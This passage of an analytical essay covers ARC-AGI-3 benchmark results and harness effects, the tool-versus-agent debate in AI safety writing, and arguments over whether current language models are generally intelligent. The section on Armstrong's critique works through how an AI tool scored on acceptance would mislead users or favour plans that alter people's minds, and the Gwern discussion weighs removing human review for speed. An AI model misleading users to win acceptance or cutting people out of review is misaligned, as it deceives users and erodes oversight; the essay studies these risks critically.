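With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points. Oddly, no reasoning was better than a little in the standard harness. This may be because a model with its hidden reasoning switched off does more of its working in the visible reply, which it keeps.

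The standard score compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. The adapter score measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Many reports mix the two, misleadingly comparing Astra's adapter score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's standard score of 7.8%. As The Next Web says, the fair comparison is between Astra's standard score of 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

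OpenAI had raised the issue before Astra existed, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The paper describes an environment, cd82, in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first of six levels. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Chollet accepted such settings if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and all customers can use them. The Decoder reports that he also saw "a potential parity issue" between companies.

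That condition separates the adapter from software written for particular games. An early harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one environment and left it at 0.0% on another. Much of the intelligence there had come from the people who wrote the harness. Results on the public games are even weaker evidence of general intelligence. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues got 99% from models that scored far lower without the harness. ARC Prize has also released a program that gets 100% on the same games by replaying human moves.

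The adapter score seems more relevant for a comparison with people. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment before. A person who lost every unwritten thought after each move would also play badly. But long projects require deciding what to write down, and a general system ought to have that skill. Even the newest models are uneven at it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the standard harness GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2%, and Gemini 4 Argon falls from 97.5% to 49.8%. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore saturated with the adapter but not in the standard harness.

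### Good at the first version, lost in the third

The series also offers a rare chance to check whether success on one test of novelty carries over to the next. For many models it does not:

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
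| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.2% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the first two versions. On the third, one scores 72.4% and the other 2.6%. Different harnesses may account for part of this gap, since ARC Prize does not label the harness behind each figure in this table. They are unlikely to account for most of it, because the settings that helped GPT-5.6 Sol only tripled its score, and three times 2.6% is less than 8%.

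It would have been wrong to infer a general ability to learn new rules from a score of 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, both for Inkling 2 Small and for GPT-5.6 under standard conditions. As with the general factor, good scores on known tests did not guarantee success on a new one. This also limits what we should infer from a score of 100% on the third version, impressive as it is.

### Did ARC Prize move the goalposts?

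ARC Prize congratulated OpenAI on Astra's result but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation observed that the test environments have fixed goals and deterministic rules (the same action in the same situation always has the same effect), while the real world is messier and more open-ended. It is now working on a harder test. Anyone who thinks AGI has arrived may see this as changing the standard after a model has met it.

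ARC Prize has a good defence against the charge that it changed its position in response to a result it disliked, because that position was already on record. It says it made clear at the launch that saturation would not be "proof of achieving AGI". *ARC-AGI-3*, published months before Astra, calls the gap between AI and human-level intelligence "definitionally a moving target" and says new versions will be needed as models improve. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. According to TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of a launch-day broadcast, work on a fourth version had already begun in March and a fifth was planned.

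But ARC Prize's other statements were less careful. It wrote on one page that we can declare AGI when a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans", and it promoted ARC-AGI-3 as the first formal measure of this. When it released the human results, it wrote: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." A few months later, a model beat the human baseline for learning efficiency on nearly every level. ARC Prize had treated low scores as evidence about AGI even though the games were just as closed and deterministic then.

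There is some logic to this asymmetry. Suppose that a generally intelligent system would pass ARC-AGI-3 99% of the time and a less general one 30% of the time, and that someone starts out 20% confident that a certain model is generally intelligent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

- after a failure: 0.2 × 0.01/(0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.4%
- after a pass: 0.2 × 0.99/(0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 45%

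The figures are invented, but they show that failing a test can be almost conclusive evidence against general intelligence, while passing must be some evidence for it but can still be inconclusive. A critic can fairly insist that ARC Prize, having treated failure as strong evidence, should say how far Astra's success raised its estimate, because "meaningful progress" is vague.

How much a pass should raise our confidence that a system is general depends on how likely a less general system is to pass. The sceptics have a point that preparation could make this more likely. Chollet's formula divides by both what a system already knew and the experience it needed, but counting actions measures only the experience inside the game. The count is a fair measure of learning efficiency if people and models start with similar relevant knowledge, which is why the designers tried to avoid anything resembling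 existing games. A model that had practised on thousands of artificial games of this type would start far ahead and still get full credit. ARC Prize does not discuss in its post on Astra whether OpenAI had trained the model that way. Either a real advance in learning or that kind of training would explain the jump from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months in the same harness.

Those who think AGI has arrived can fairly reject the simplest sceptical explanation, that these systems only retrieve memorised answers. A system that did only that could not have worked out the rules of dozens of unpublished games in fewer moves than most people needed. ARC Prize agrees that reasoning models can adapt to new tasks to some degree, but it had not promised to call this AGI.

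The successor, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. This could strengthen the critics' case. The first three versions were persuasive because ordinary people could solve them, and Chollet's finishing line depends on tasks of that kind. But few people invent anything very original in a 90-minute session. If members of the public can do the new tasks and the leading models cannot, ARC Prize will have shown another gap. If most of the public fail too, the test may still be useful, but it will no longer measure the distance between machines and ordinary human intelligence.

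## Tools, oracles and agents

ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to act and then respond to the results, whereas the earlier ARC puzzles and most exams require only an answer. People who worried about dangerous AI were debating this difference long before language models could do either. They disagreed about whether a very capable AI had to be an agent or could remain a tool, and their debate produced much of the vocabulary for describing AI systems.

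### Karnofsky's tool

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donations to the institute, which studied the risks of superhuman AI. The institute expected such an AI to pursue a goal of its own and wanted to make sure the goal was harmless. Karnofsky objected that the institute had ignored a safer possibility, an AI that works like Google Maps.

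On his definitions, tools and agents start with the same calculation. Given a set of data D, they work out which action A would do best on some measure P. They differ in what happens next:

- A tool displays A, its likely consequences and other actions that score well.
- An agent carries out A.

Suppose a route planner finds routes that take 32, 35 and 41 minutes. It shows all three and recommends the fastest. A driver who knows that a school on the fastest route is about to let out can choose the 35-minute route instead. A driverless car would simply set off on the 32-minute route.

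Karnofsky thought that practically all existing software could run as a tool. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score for each. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves considering and scoring possible actions before taking one. If so, programmers could keep those steps and leave out the instruction to act. He concluded that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work".

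One objection was that a tool might need more data, and that collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that the tool would treat its data set, D, as fixed and display a proposal for getting more data if that would help. People could stop reviewing certain kinds of proposal once experience had shown they were safe. He also thought a tool could help build a better version of itself, as long as the process stopped after a set number of rounds and produced another tool.

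### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". This definition restricts only the system's outputs, so an oracle could still have a goal, such as making accurate predictions, and choose answers that push people into behaving predictably. Karnofsky insisted that his tool was different from the oracles he had read about, which were either hostile AIs locked in a box or AIs carefully designed to want to be helpful. A tool would have no wants at all.

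Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added two further types. Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), summarises the scheme:

- An oracle only answers questions. A pocket calculator is a superhuman oracle for arithmetic.
- A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one.
- A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of aims that may be very long-term.
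- A tool, unlike the others, is not directed at a goal.

The boundaries between these categories are loose. An oracle may be a tool, or it may be an agent whose only permitted action is to answer. Arbital's *Oracle* classifies oracles as a kind of genie, presumably because answering a question is one way of carrying out a command. A genie that describes its plan and waits for permission behaves much like a tool until it gets that permission. Grace points out that even an AI doing an ordinary office job by itself would count as a sovereign.

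Bostrom also thought that each type could more or less imitate the others. For example, someone with a good enough oracle could ask it for the blueprint of a genie. The types could therefore ultimately achieve the same things, and they differ mainly in how people would control them.

### Drexler's services

All of these schemes describe a single system. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general intelligence could instead belong to a large collection of systems, which he called "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS). Each service does a bounded job, such as recognising speech or designing a part, and one of those jobs is developing new services. The collection can therefore extend itself to almost any task, although no single service has to be general.

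Drexler's best example is translation. A superb translator would need to know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry, because all of these come up in texts. But each job consists of turning one text into another, so a system trained to translate well and efficiently gains nothing by making plans that extend beyond the translation. A system can therefore know a great deal about the world without having any tendency to act on it.

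He used a similar argument against the idea that AI could improve itself rapidly only by becoming an agent that rewrites its own code. AI research consists of tasks, so if AI gradually automates human tasks, it will automate these too. AI would then speed up its own development without any single system modifying itself. In his account, agents are one kind of AI product among many.

A single language model now translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions, whereas Drexler had expected a different system for each. He later acknowledged this, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. His point about translation still holds, because a general model can do a bounded job.

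### Breadth and autonomy

People in these debates often confuse how broad a system's competence is with how much it acts on its own. Ordinary examples show that the two vary independently.

| System | Range of competence | What it does without a person | Closest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Recommends a move | Tool |
| Protein-structure predictor | One scientific problem | Computes a molecule's shape | Tool |
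| Route planner | One practical problem | Displays routes | Tool |
| Question-answering model | Very wide | Writes an answer | Oracle |
| Driverless car | One activity, in varied conditions | Steers and brakes for a whole trip | Genie |
| Coding agent | Wide, within computer work | Edits files, runs programs and responds to the results | Genie |

The driverless car is much more autonomous than the question-answering model and much narrower. A car that goes where its passenger tells it and then waits seems closer to a genie than a sovereign, though one reader of Grace's guide listed self-driving cars as sovereigns. A coding agent would become more like a sovereign if its owner gave it a standing aim, such as keeping a website running, and left it alone for months.

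The physicist Anthony Aguirre splits AGI into autonomy, generality and intelligence, where intelligence means how well a system does its tasks. A chess engine is superhuman in that respect but is neither general nor autonomous. A top score on one exam shows a high level of skill, and top scores on many varied exams are some evidence of generality. Benchmark scores provide little evidence of autonomy unless the tasks require the system to act.

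Grace separates two aspects of autonomy: goal-directedness (how far a system acts on a set of preferences) and oversight (how much say people keep in what it does). The two usually trade off, because a system that people direct closely has less need to direct itself. But she can imagine exceptions, such as a program that continually turns scientific papers into readable books. It would run unsupervised without pursuing a goal.

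### A plan that nobody reads

A tool is supposed to be safe because a person reviews its plan before anything happens. Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, questioned how much the person would understand. Suppose someone asks a superintelligent tool how to prevent human suffering. Choosing would be easy if the options were "kill all humans" and "cure all diseases", but a real plan would more likely consist of steps such as running a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician. Nobody could tell from these steps what the plan would lead to, so the person would have to rely on the tool's summary.

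Armstrong argued that the rule for writing summaries would then be as hard to get right as an agent's goal. If a good summary is one that people later agree was good, a plan that ends by altering people's minds scores very well. He added that a plan people would abandon halfway achieves nothing, so the search would favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

This argument depends on what exactly the tool maximises. Two rules sound alike:

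- adviser: choose the action a with the highest expected P if a is carried out
- persuader: choose the message m with the highest expected P if m is displayed

Suppose plan A is worth 100 and plan B is worth 60. People who understand plan A accept it only 10% of the time, but they would accept it 95% of the time if it were described misleadingly. They accept plan B 90% of the time. The adviser ignores acceptance, so it ranks A first and has no reason to mislead. The persuader multiplies each plan's value by its chance of acceptance. This gives 10 for A described honestly, 54 for B and 95 for A described misleadingly, so the persuader misleads.

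Armstrong's tool is a persuader. Drexler argued that developers can build advisers instead, since advice can be excellent without being designed to win acceptance. That seems right, and it also answers the worry about plans that people would abandon, because an adviser evaluates plans on the assumption that people will finish them. It does not solve the problem of understanding, because an honest ranking gives users little protection if the summary leaves out a harm they would have cared about. Drexler also conceded that competition may favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing". Training a model on users' votes for the answers they prefer already moves it towards the persuader's rule.

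If people always follow the plan without checking it, the software is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition, since it only displays the plan. In practice, though, it works like an agent that acts through people. The writer Gwern Branwen makes this point about route planners in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that drivers become "appendages" of the software and can make traffic worse for everyone through an effect called Braess's paradox.

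A standard example of the paradox has 4,000 drivers and two routes into a town. Each route combines a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, with a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. One route starts with its narrow road and the other ends with it. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then a route planner shows drivers a short lane between the routes that lets them use both narrow roads. The lane is faster for each driver whatever the others do, so all 4,000 take it. Each trip now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, 15 minutes longer than before, even though the planner doesn't control any of the cars.

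Showing users a plan protects people only to the extent that the users would notice a bad plan and refuse it. Whether an AI system is a tool in the sense that matters for safety therefore depends partly on its users.

### An oracle in a loop

The other hard case starts with a model that only answers questions. A programmer connects it to a computer as follows:

1. A short program sends the model a goal and a description of the computer's current state, and asks for the next command.
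2. The model answers with a command.
3. The program runs the command and adds the result to the description.
4. The cycle repeats until the model answers that the task is finished.

Each time the program calls the model, the model only answers a question, so it meets the definition of an oracle. The model and program together are an agent in Karnofsky's sense, because the program carries out the model's commands. Whether GPT-6 Astra is a tool or an agent therefore depends on the harness it runs in, as its ARC-AGI-3 score did.

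The program that runs the model's commands contributes no judgement and would run a harmful command as readily as a useful one, which makes it hard to argue that only the program acts and the model is still an oracle. Developers also now train models on long tasks of this kind and reward answers for what they lead to several steps later, so these models are no longer just question-answerers connected to a computer.

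### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, had written about oracles before Karnofsky's critique. He argued that even a question-answering AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to choose what to learn and pick a good answer out of countless bad ones. Karnofsky's response, in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), was that this was vague and did not address ordinary software, which searches through huge numbers of options without any goal beyond the calculation. Karnofsky's argument is stronger, because a route planner needs a criterion for good routes, but that does not give it a reason to mislead the driver.

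Yudkowsky's direct reply was stronger. According to a summary on LessWrong, the forum that hosted the debate, he argued that tool AI shared many of the difficulties of agents and that few leading thinkers on AGI had proposed it.

His central complaint was that "just show me the plan" is simple to say in English but not to implement. A planner that could handle any problem would need four abilities that nobody then knew how to build: understanding what the user wants, predicting the consequences of actions, finding good plans without checking every possibility, and explaining the chosen plan. Google Maps uses a graph of roads and a well-known search method. A general planner would have far more options than it could examine, so its suggestions would depend on the quirks of its search as well as on the user's wishes.

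Yudkowsky worried most about explaining an AI's answers to people. If Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence that will make a cancer-curing protein, nobody can confirm by looking at it that the protein will fold as predicted. Rewarding the AI for predictions that people understand brings other dangers. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

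Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for approval. He pointed out that computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, factory robots move and trading programs make trades without a person approving each action. In his view, people notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they deal with. He also argued that building a safe tool would take nearly the same expertise as building a safe agent, so Karnofsky's proposal did not make the institute's work pointless.

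In the discussion that followed, Karnofsky answered that Google Maps does not think as people do either, yet its users still get a map they can read. Later developments support each of them on different points. Understanding requests turned out to be much easier than Yudkowsky feared, since language models usually interpret requests as users intend and seldom take them absurdly literally. Faithful explanation is still a problem. Gu and colleagues found that models justified correct medical answers with features that were not in the image. Yudkowsky's observation about ordinary software was also a good reason to doubt that tools would remain the default.

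### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

Gwern's essay goes further than Yudkowsky's reply and argues that agents will outcompete tools. Its main premises are that acting is worth more than advising and that a system is more capable when it can choose its own data and computations.

**Acting is worth more.** Most people who ask for directions want to be at their destination, and a car that takes them there is better than a map. People in the loop also slow things down, and a formula known as Amdahl's law shows by how much. If a person takes up a share h of the time in a process, and the machine's part becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by:

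1/(h + (1 − h)/k)

In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so h = 0.5. Making the machine ten times faster makes the whole system only 1.8 times faster, and no machine can more than double the system's speed. The person then accounts for 91% of the remaining time, so removing them becomes far more tempting.

People can also stop being useful for checking a machine's work. In "advanced chess", where human players may consult engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly chose among moves that engines suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square, and people contributed mainly by preparing openings.

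Drexler answers that competition gives little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. Amdahl's law partly supports this. If a company spends a year building a factory and 1% of that time deciding on the design, then h = 0.01. Machines that do everything else ten times faster speed up the project by a factor of 9.2 with the human decision and 10 without it, so keeping the person slows the project only slightly. But if the machines are a thousand times faster, the factors are 91 and 1,000. Human review adds relatively little delay when decisions are slow and important, but the relative delay grows as the rest of the work gets faster.

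Gwern accepts that law, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may delay agents, but maintains that the pressure towards them will persist. This states the premise fairly, as a tendency that allows exceptions. When a mistake would be very serious and a check takes little time, a buyer may reasonably want the check.

**Choosing data and computations makes a system more capable.** This is the more original premise. Suppose an engineer wants to know at which of 1,000 temperature settings a material starts to fail. If she has to fix all her tests in advance, she needs almost 1,000 to be sure of finding it. If she can choose each test after seeing the last result, she can halve the remaining range each time, so ten tests are enough (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of AI. A network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on and how long to compute.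 A training program can choose which examples to learn from, and a design program can choose which network to build. A system that interacts with the world can choose its own experiments.

But these choices are very different kinds of "action". When a model extends its reasoning or focuses on one paragraph, it does nothing outside the computer. It still displays its result and waits, so Karnofsky would call it a tool. Reasoning models such as o3 confirm Gwern's point about computation without being agents in Karnofsky's sense.

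Gwern replies that no hard boundary separates an algorithm from its environment, only layers, and that a system can do more as it controls more of them. That is true, but a user can still limit which layers a system controls. Letting a model search the web is a smaller step than letting it send emails. How much a system gains from acting on its environment also depends on the task. Tools added only about eight points to Claude Mythos Preview's score on Humanity's Last Exam, but an AI trying to discover how an unfamiliar material behaves would gain far more from running experiments.

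Early language models fit this premise poorly. They learned from a fixed collection of text, none of which they had chosen, and became more general than any earlier system that learned by acting. Gwern takes GPT-3 as a sign that a system can pick up agent-like behaviour without anyone designing it to act, because GPT-3 learned only to predict text and could still imitate agents well. That supports the essay's title but weakens its claim that the most intelligent systems will be those that learn by acting. Developers have since trained language models by trial and error as well, so the abilities of current systems come partly from each method.

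Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can choose only to communicate, as a tool does, so a tool's options are a subset of an agent's. The best choice from a set is at least as good as the best choice from any of its subsets.

The proof is valid for an ideal agent, and Gwern states the main condition, that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting helps. A real agent may act when it should have held back. The proof also counts only performance on the task, and having more options can be a disadvantage in other ways. A hospital might let a program read patient records but not change them, because it values the certainty that the program cannot change them.

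The argument depends mostly on its economic premise. The capability premise shows that systems benefit from making choices, but a system can make many of those choices and still be a tool.

### How the forecast turned out

Karnofsky's "default picture" was partly advice about what to assume, but people have reasonably treated it as a forecast. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Ben West (2023) compared it with the claims of Yudkowsky and Gwern and asked which had proved accurate, but gave no verdict himself. One reader credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, because developers were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. Another thought both sides had been fairly wrong, since chatbots were far more general than advocates of tools had expected but hardly acted at all.

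In 2023 the evidence still favoured Karnofsky on the main point. The most general AI systems were chatbots, and people typically read their output and decided what to do with it. Many of his opponents had expected such general ability to require an agent.

By 2026 the default had changed, at least for the leading models, which developers now build and sell as agents. OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra included agent tests as well as exams, and Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. How reliably such agents finish real work is a separate question. One participant in the 2023 discussion had said he would count himself very wrong if, five years later, the leading systems were still little more than autocomplete and could not carry out long series of actions on their own. He had already been proved right about the actions by 2026.

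Karnofsky was right that a very general system could work as a tool, and roughly right about how the first ones would work. But he was wrong to expect tools to remain the default, and Gwern's economic premise explains why better than anything in Yudkowsky's reply. A reader of Karnofsky's critique had made the point in 2012, arguing that people already wanted agents, such as robots that clean the living room, and that the technology for a tool AGI would also be the technology for an agent.

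Karnofsky's description of the mechanism was also inaccurate. He imagined a program that lists actions and scores them, with a separate instruction to act that programmers could leave out. Language models have no such list, and no line of code separates considering actions from scoring them. But acting on a model's output is still a separate step. Anyone can show the text to a person or pass it to a program that runs it, and switching between the two takes very little code. This keeps tools available but also makes it hard for them to stay the norm.

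Karnofsky had also expected that anyone who built an agent would be "deliberately ignoring conventional wisdom" about safety in order to gain power. Most users instead adopted agents gradually, by allowing a model to search the web, then run code, then edit files. This is close to the procedure he had recommended for data collection, in which people stop reviewing each kind of action once it seems to work. Users can still have a coding agent show every change and wait for approval, which makes it a tool as long as they read the changes.

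## Whether a system that only answers questions can be generally intelligent

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can be generally intelligent even if it only answers questions, and concludes that current language models already are. Chen, Belkin and their two co-authors, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, published the piece as a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. It drew critical replies in *Nature* and long arguments among philosophers online.

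### The argument from fairness

The core of the argument has three premises:

1. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they behave, without examining their brains.
2. Current language models supply behavioural evidence that is at least as good as what we accept from people.
3. Fairness requires us to judge machines by the standard we use for people.
4. So current language models have general intelligence.

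Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth is ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth is strong performance within them. They set no exact threshold. Instead, they expect readers to compare other systems with people, who clearly have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which clearly lack it.

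An article by Erika Johnson for the University of California describes three tiers of evidence for general intelligence. The lowest is conversation good enough to pass a Turing test. The middle, expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads (international contests for school students) and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues argue that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would mean nearly everyone we know lacks general intelligence.

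They also list things that general intelligence does not require, including perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike way of thinking and autonomy. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that language models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically start work only when a user gives them a task. They compare such models to the Oracle of Delphi, the priestess whom the ancient Greeks consulted about the future. They argue that the oracle, understood as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked, would still count as intelligent.

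### What the Turing test result adds

The evidence for the lowest tier comes from an experiment at the same university. In Alan Turing's test, proposed in 1950, a machine tries to pass as a person in a typed conversation. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had interrogators message a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then say which was the person. (Benjamin Bergen is not related to the *Nature* comment, which Leon Bergen co-wrote.) If interrogators cannot tell the two apart, they should choose the machine in about half the games. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 185 of 254, or 73%.

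GPT-4.5 did this when prompted to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When prompted only to convince the interrogator and given some background facts, it won 36% of its games. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%. In a later experiment with 15-minute games, GPT-5 won 59% with the persona prompt.

A few lines about slang doubled the model's win rate, though they can hardly have made it twice as intelligent. The interrogators mostly weren't testing intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of the games, asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and most often cited the witness's style of language as the reason for their verdicts. Benjamin Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

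Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks do not explain the whole result, because the model had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This is only partly convincing, since style can decide the game if interrogators judge both witnesses by it. Still, the model had to follow whatever the interrogator brought up, which ELIZA usually failed to do. The result is some evidence of conversational ability, which is all that the lowest tier requires.

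The case for premise 2 therefore depends mainly on the expert tier. Hardly anyone could match a leading model's results across mathematics, medicine, law and programming. Premise 2 is true if those results mean the same for a model as they would for a person, but most critics deny that they do.

### A table with every conversation in it

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that behaves like an intelligent person but has no intelligence. It works as follows:

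1. Programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and keep those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite.
2. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.
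4. This continues until the hour is up.

Block's machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Whether a system is intelligent therefore depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. Commenting on the *Nature* piece, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the same example against its opening definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do.

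One reply is that nobody could build the table. Block considered a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, with 100 sentences in an hour. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table that used one atom per conversation would run out by the sixth sentence. A smaller table could store a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say and branch only at the interrogator's 50 sentences, but it would still need 10⁷⁵⁰ entries.

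Shieber (2014), in *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines*, worked out how long a test a memorizing machine could pass, given the physical limits on storing and transmitting information. His blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the answer as no more than a few seconds.

Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. That is enough to refute his target, the claim that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly, and it also counts against a purely task-based definition. But premise 1 treats behaviour as evidence of intelligence, and evidence only has to distinguish between explanations that could actually be true. A conversation can therefore be evidence of intelligence without ruling out a lookup table larger than the universe.

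Maudlin replies that the argument does not depend on the size of the table. Once we accept that an unintelligent system could behave well, how big it has to be is an open question, and he thinks language models settle it because they are unintelligent and fairly small. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which the argument was supposed to establish.

The small size of language models counts against comparing them with Block's lookup table. A model has far too little storage for all the conversations it can hold, so it must work out most of its replies in some way. Block allowed that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own. His example shows that the inner process matters to whether a system is intelligent, but it doesn't show that language models have the wrong process. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already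 have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a contributor cites research on how models pick up new patterns from a prompt, including studies of the internal circuits involved, and finds it strained to call this filling in gaps between memorised examples.

### Knowing how the system was made

Maudlin's better objection is to premise 3. He argues that we infer intelligence from behaviour by looking for the best explanation of that behaviour, which requires using everything we know, including where the system came from. A shopper can usually tell real fruit at a glance. If the shopper learns that many people have been working hard to make convincing imitations, a glance is no longer enough, and inspecting the fruit more closely would not be a bias against the imitations.

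The same exam result can be much stronger evidence of understanding for a person than for a model. Suppose that 95% of people who understand chemistry would pass a certain exam, but only 1% of people who don't. When a person passes, the odds that they understand chemistry go up by a factor of 95. Now suppose that a model trained on thousands of similar exams would have a 95% chance of passing if it understood chemistry and a 50% chance if it didn't. A pass then raises the odds by a factor of only 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. This doesn't treat the model unfairly, because the same rule is applied to both.

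This seems right, and it considerably weakens the argument where the evidence comes from exams. Tasks that a system could not easily do by reusing what it has seen provide better evidence. GPT-6 Astra's success on unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games is therefore stronger evidence than a good score on a chemistry exam, although training on similar games could have helped.

When another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance could convince him on the basis of the output alone, he answered "No, of course not". His argument supports only the weaker conclusion that we should weigh behaviour together with what we know about its origin. Sufficiently surprising behaviour could still outweigh a suspicious origin.

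In *AI and the human mind*, published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection. He argues that we know how language models work because engineers built them to predict tokens (pieces of text), and that this mechanism explains their behaviour without appeal to understanding, whereas we have no such explanation for human behaviour. He would accept that a system is AGI only if its known mechanism could not explain its behaviour.

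No computer could meet that condition, however intelligent it was, because its mechanism always accounts for what it does. Neuroscientists may one day explain human behaviour just as completely in terms of nerve cells, and people would still be intelligent. "It predicts tokens" also describes what a model produces, not how it arrives at the prediction. Leon Bergen says in Johnson's article that researchers do not have a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Without one, Vannacci can't show that the mechanism involves no understanding.

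A third critic, Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls it circular to use the same tests to build a system and to judge it. That is a good objection to a test the developers trained towards, but it doesn't rule out behavioural evidence in general. An algebra exam is still useful after students have been taught algebra, provided the problems are new.

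### Forming goals and responding to feedback

The example of the Oracle of Delphi is meant to show that a system can be intelligent without setting its own goals. Will Conner, another commenter on the Daily Nous page, considers this conclusion hasty. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. If so, a system that only answers questions could not be generally intelligent, even if it had none of the flaws of today's models.

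Chen and colleagues also argue that a system can be intelligent without a body. People would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, they point out, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Conner replies that Hawking had a body and chose his own projects. He also suggests that a body matters in this debate mainly because it provides feedback from the environment, to which an intelligent system has to adapt. Those who think a body matters need not claim that it must be human.

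Daniel Story noticed a further problem with the definition. Chen and colleagues start from "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", which is already a definition based on people, but then call it anthropocentric to demand the tasks people do with their bodies. If they keep that definition, they need a reason for leaving out motor control and choosing goals. If they rely on breadth and depth instead, the oracle can qualify, but that is a weaker result than showing that models can do almost everything people can do.

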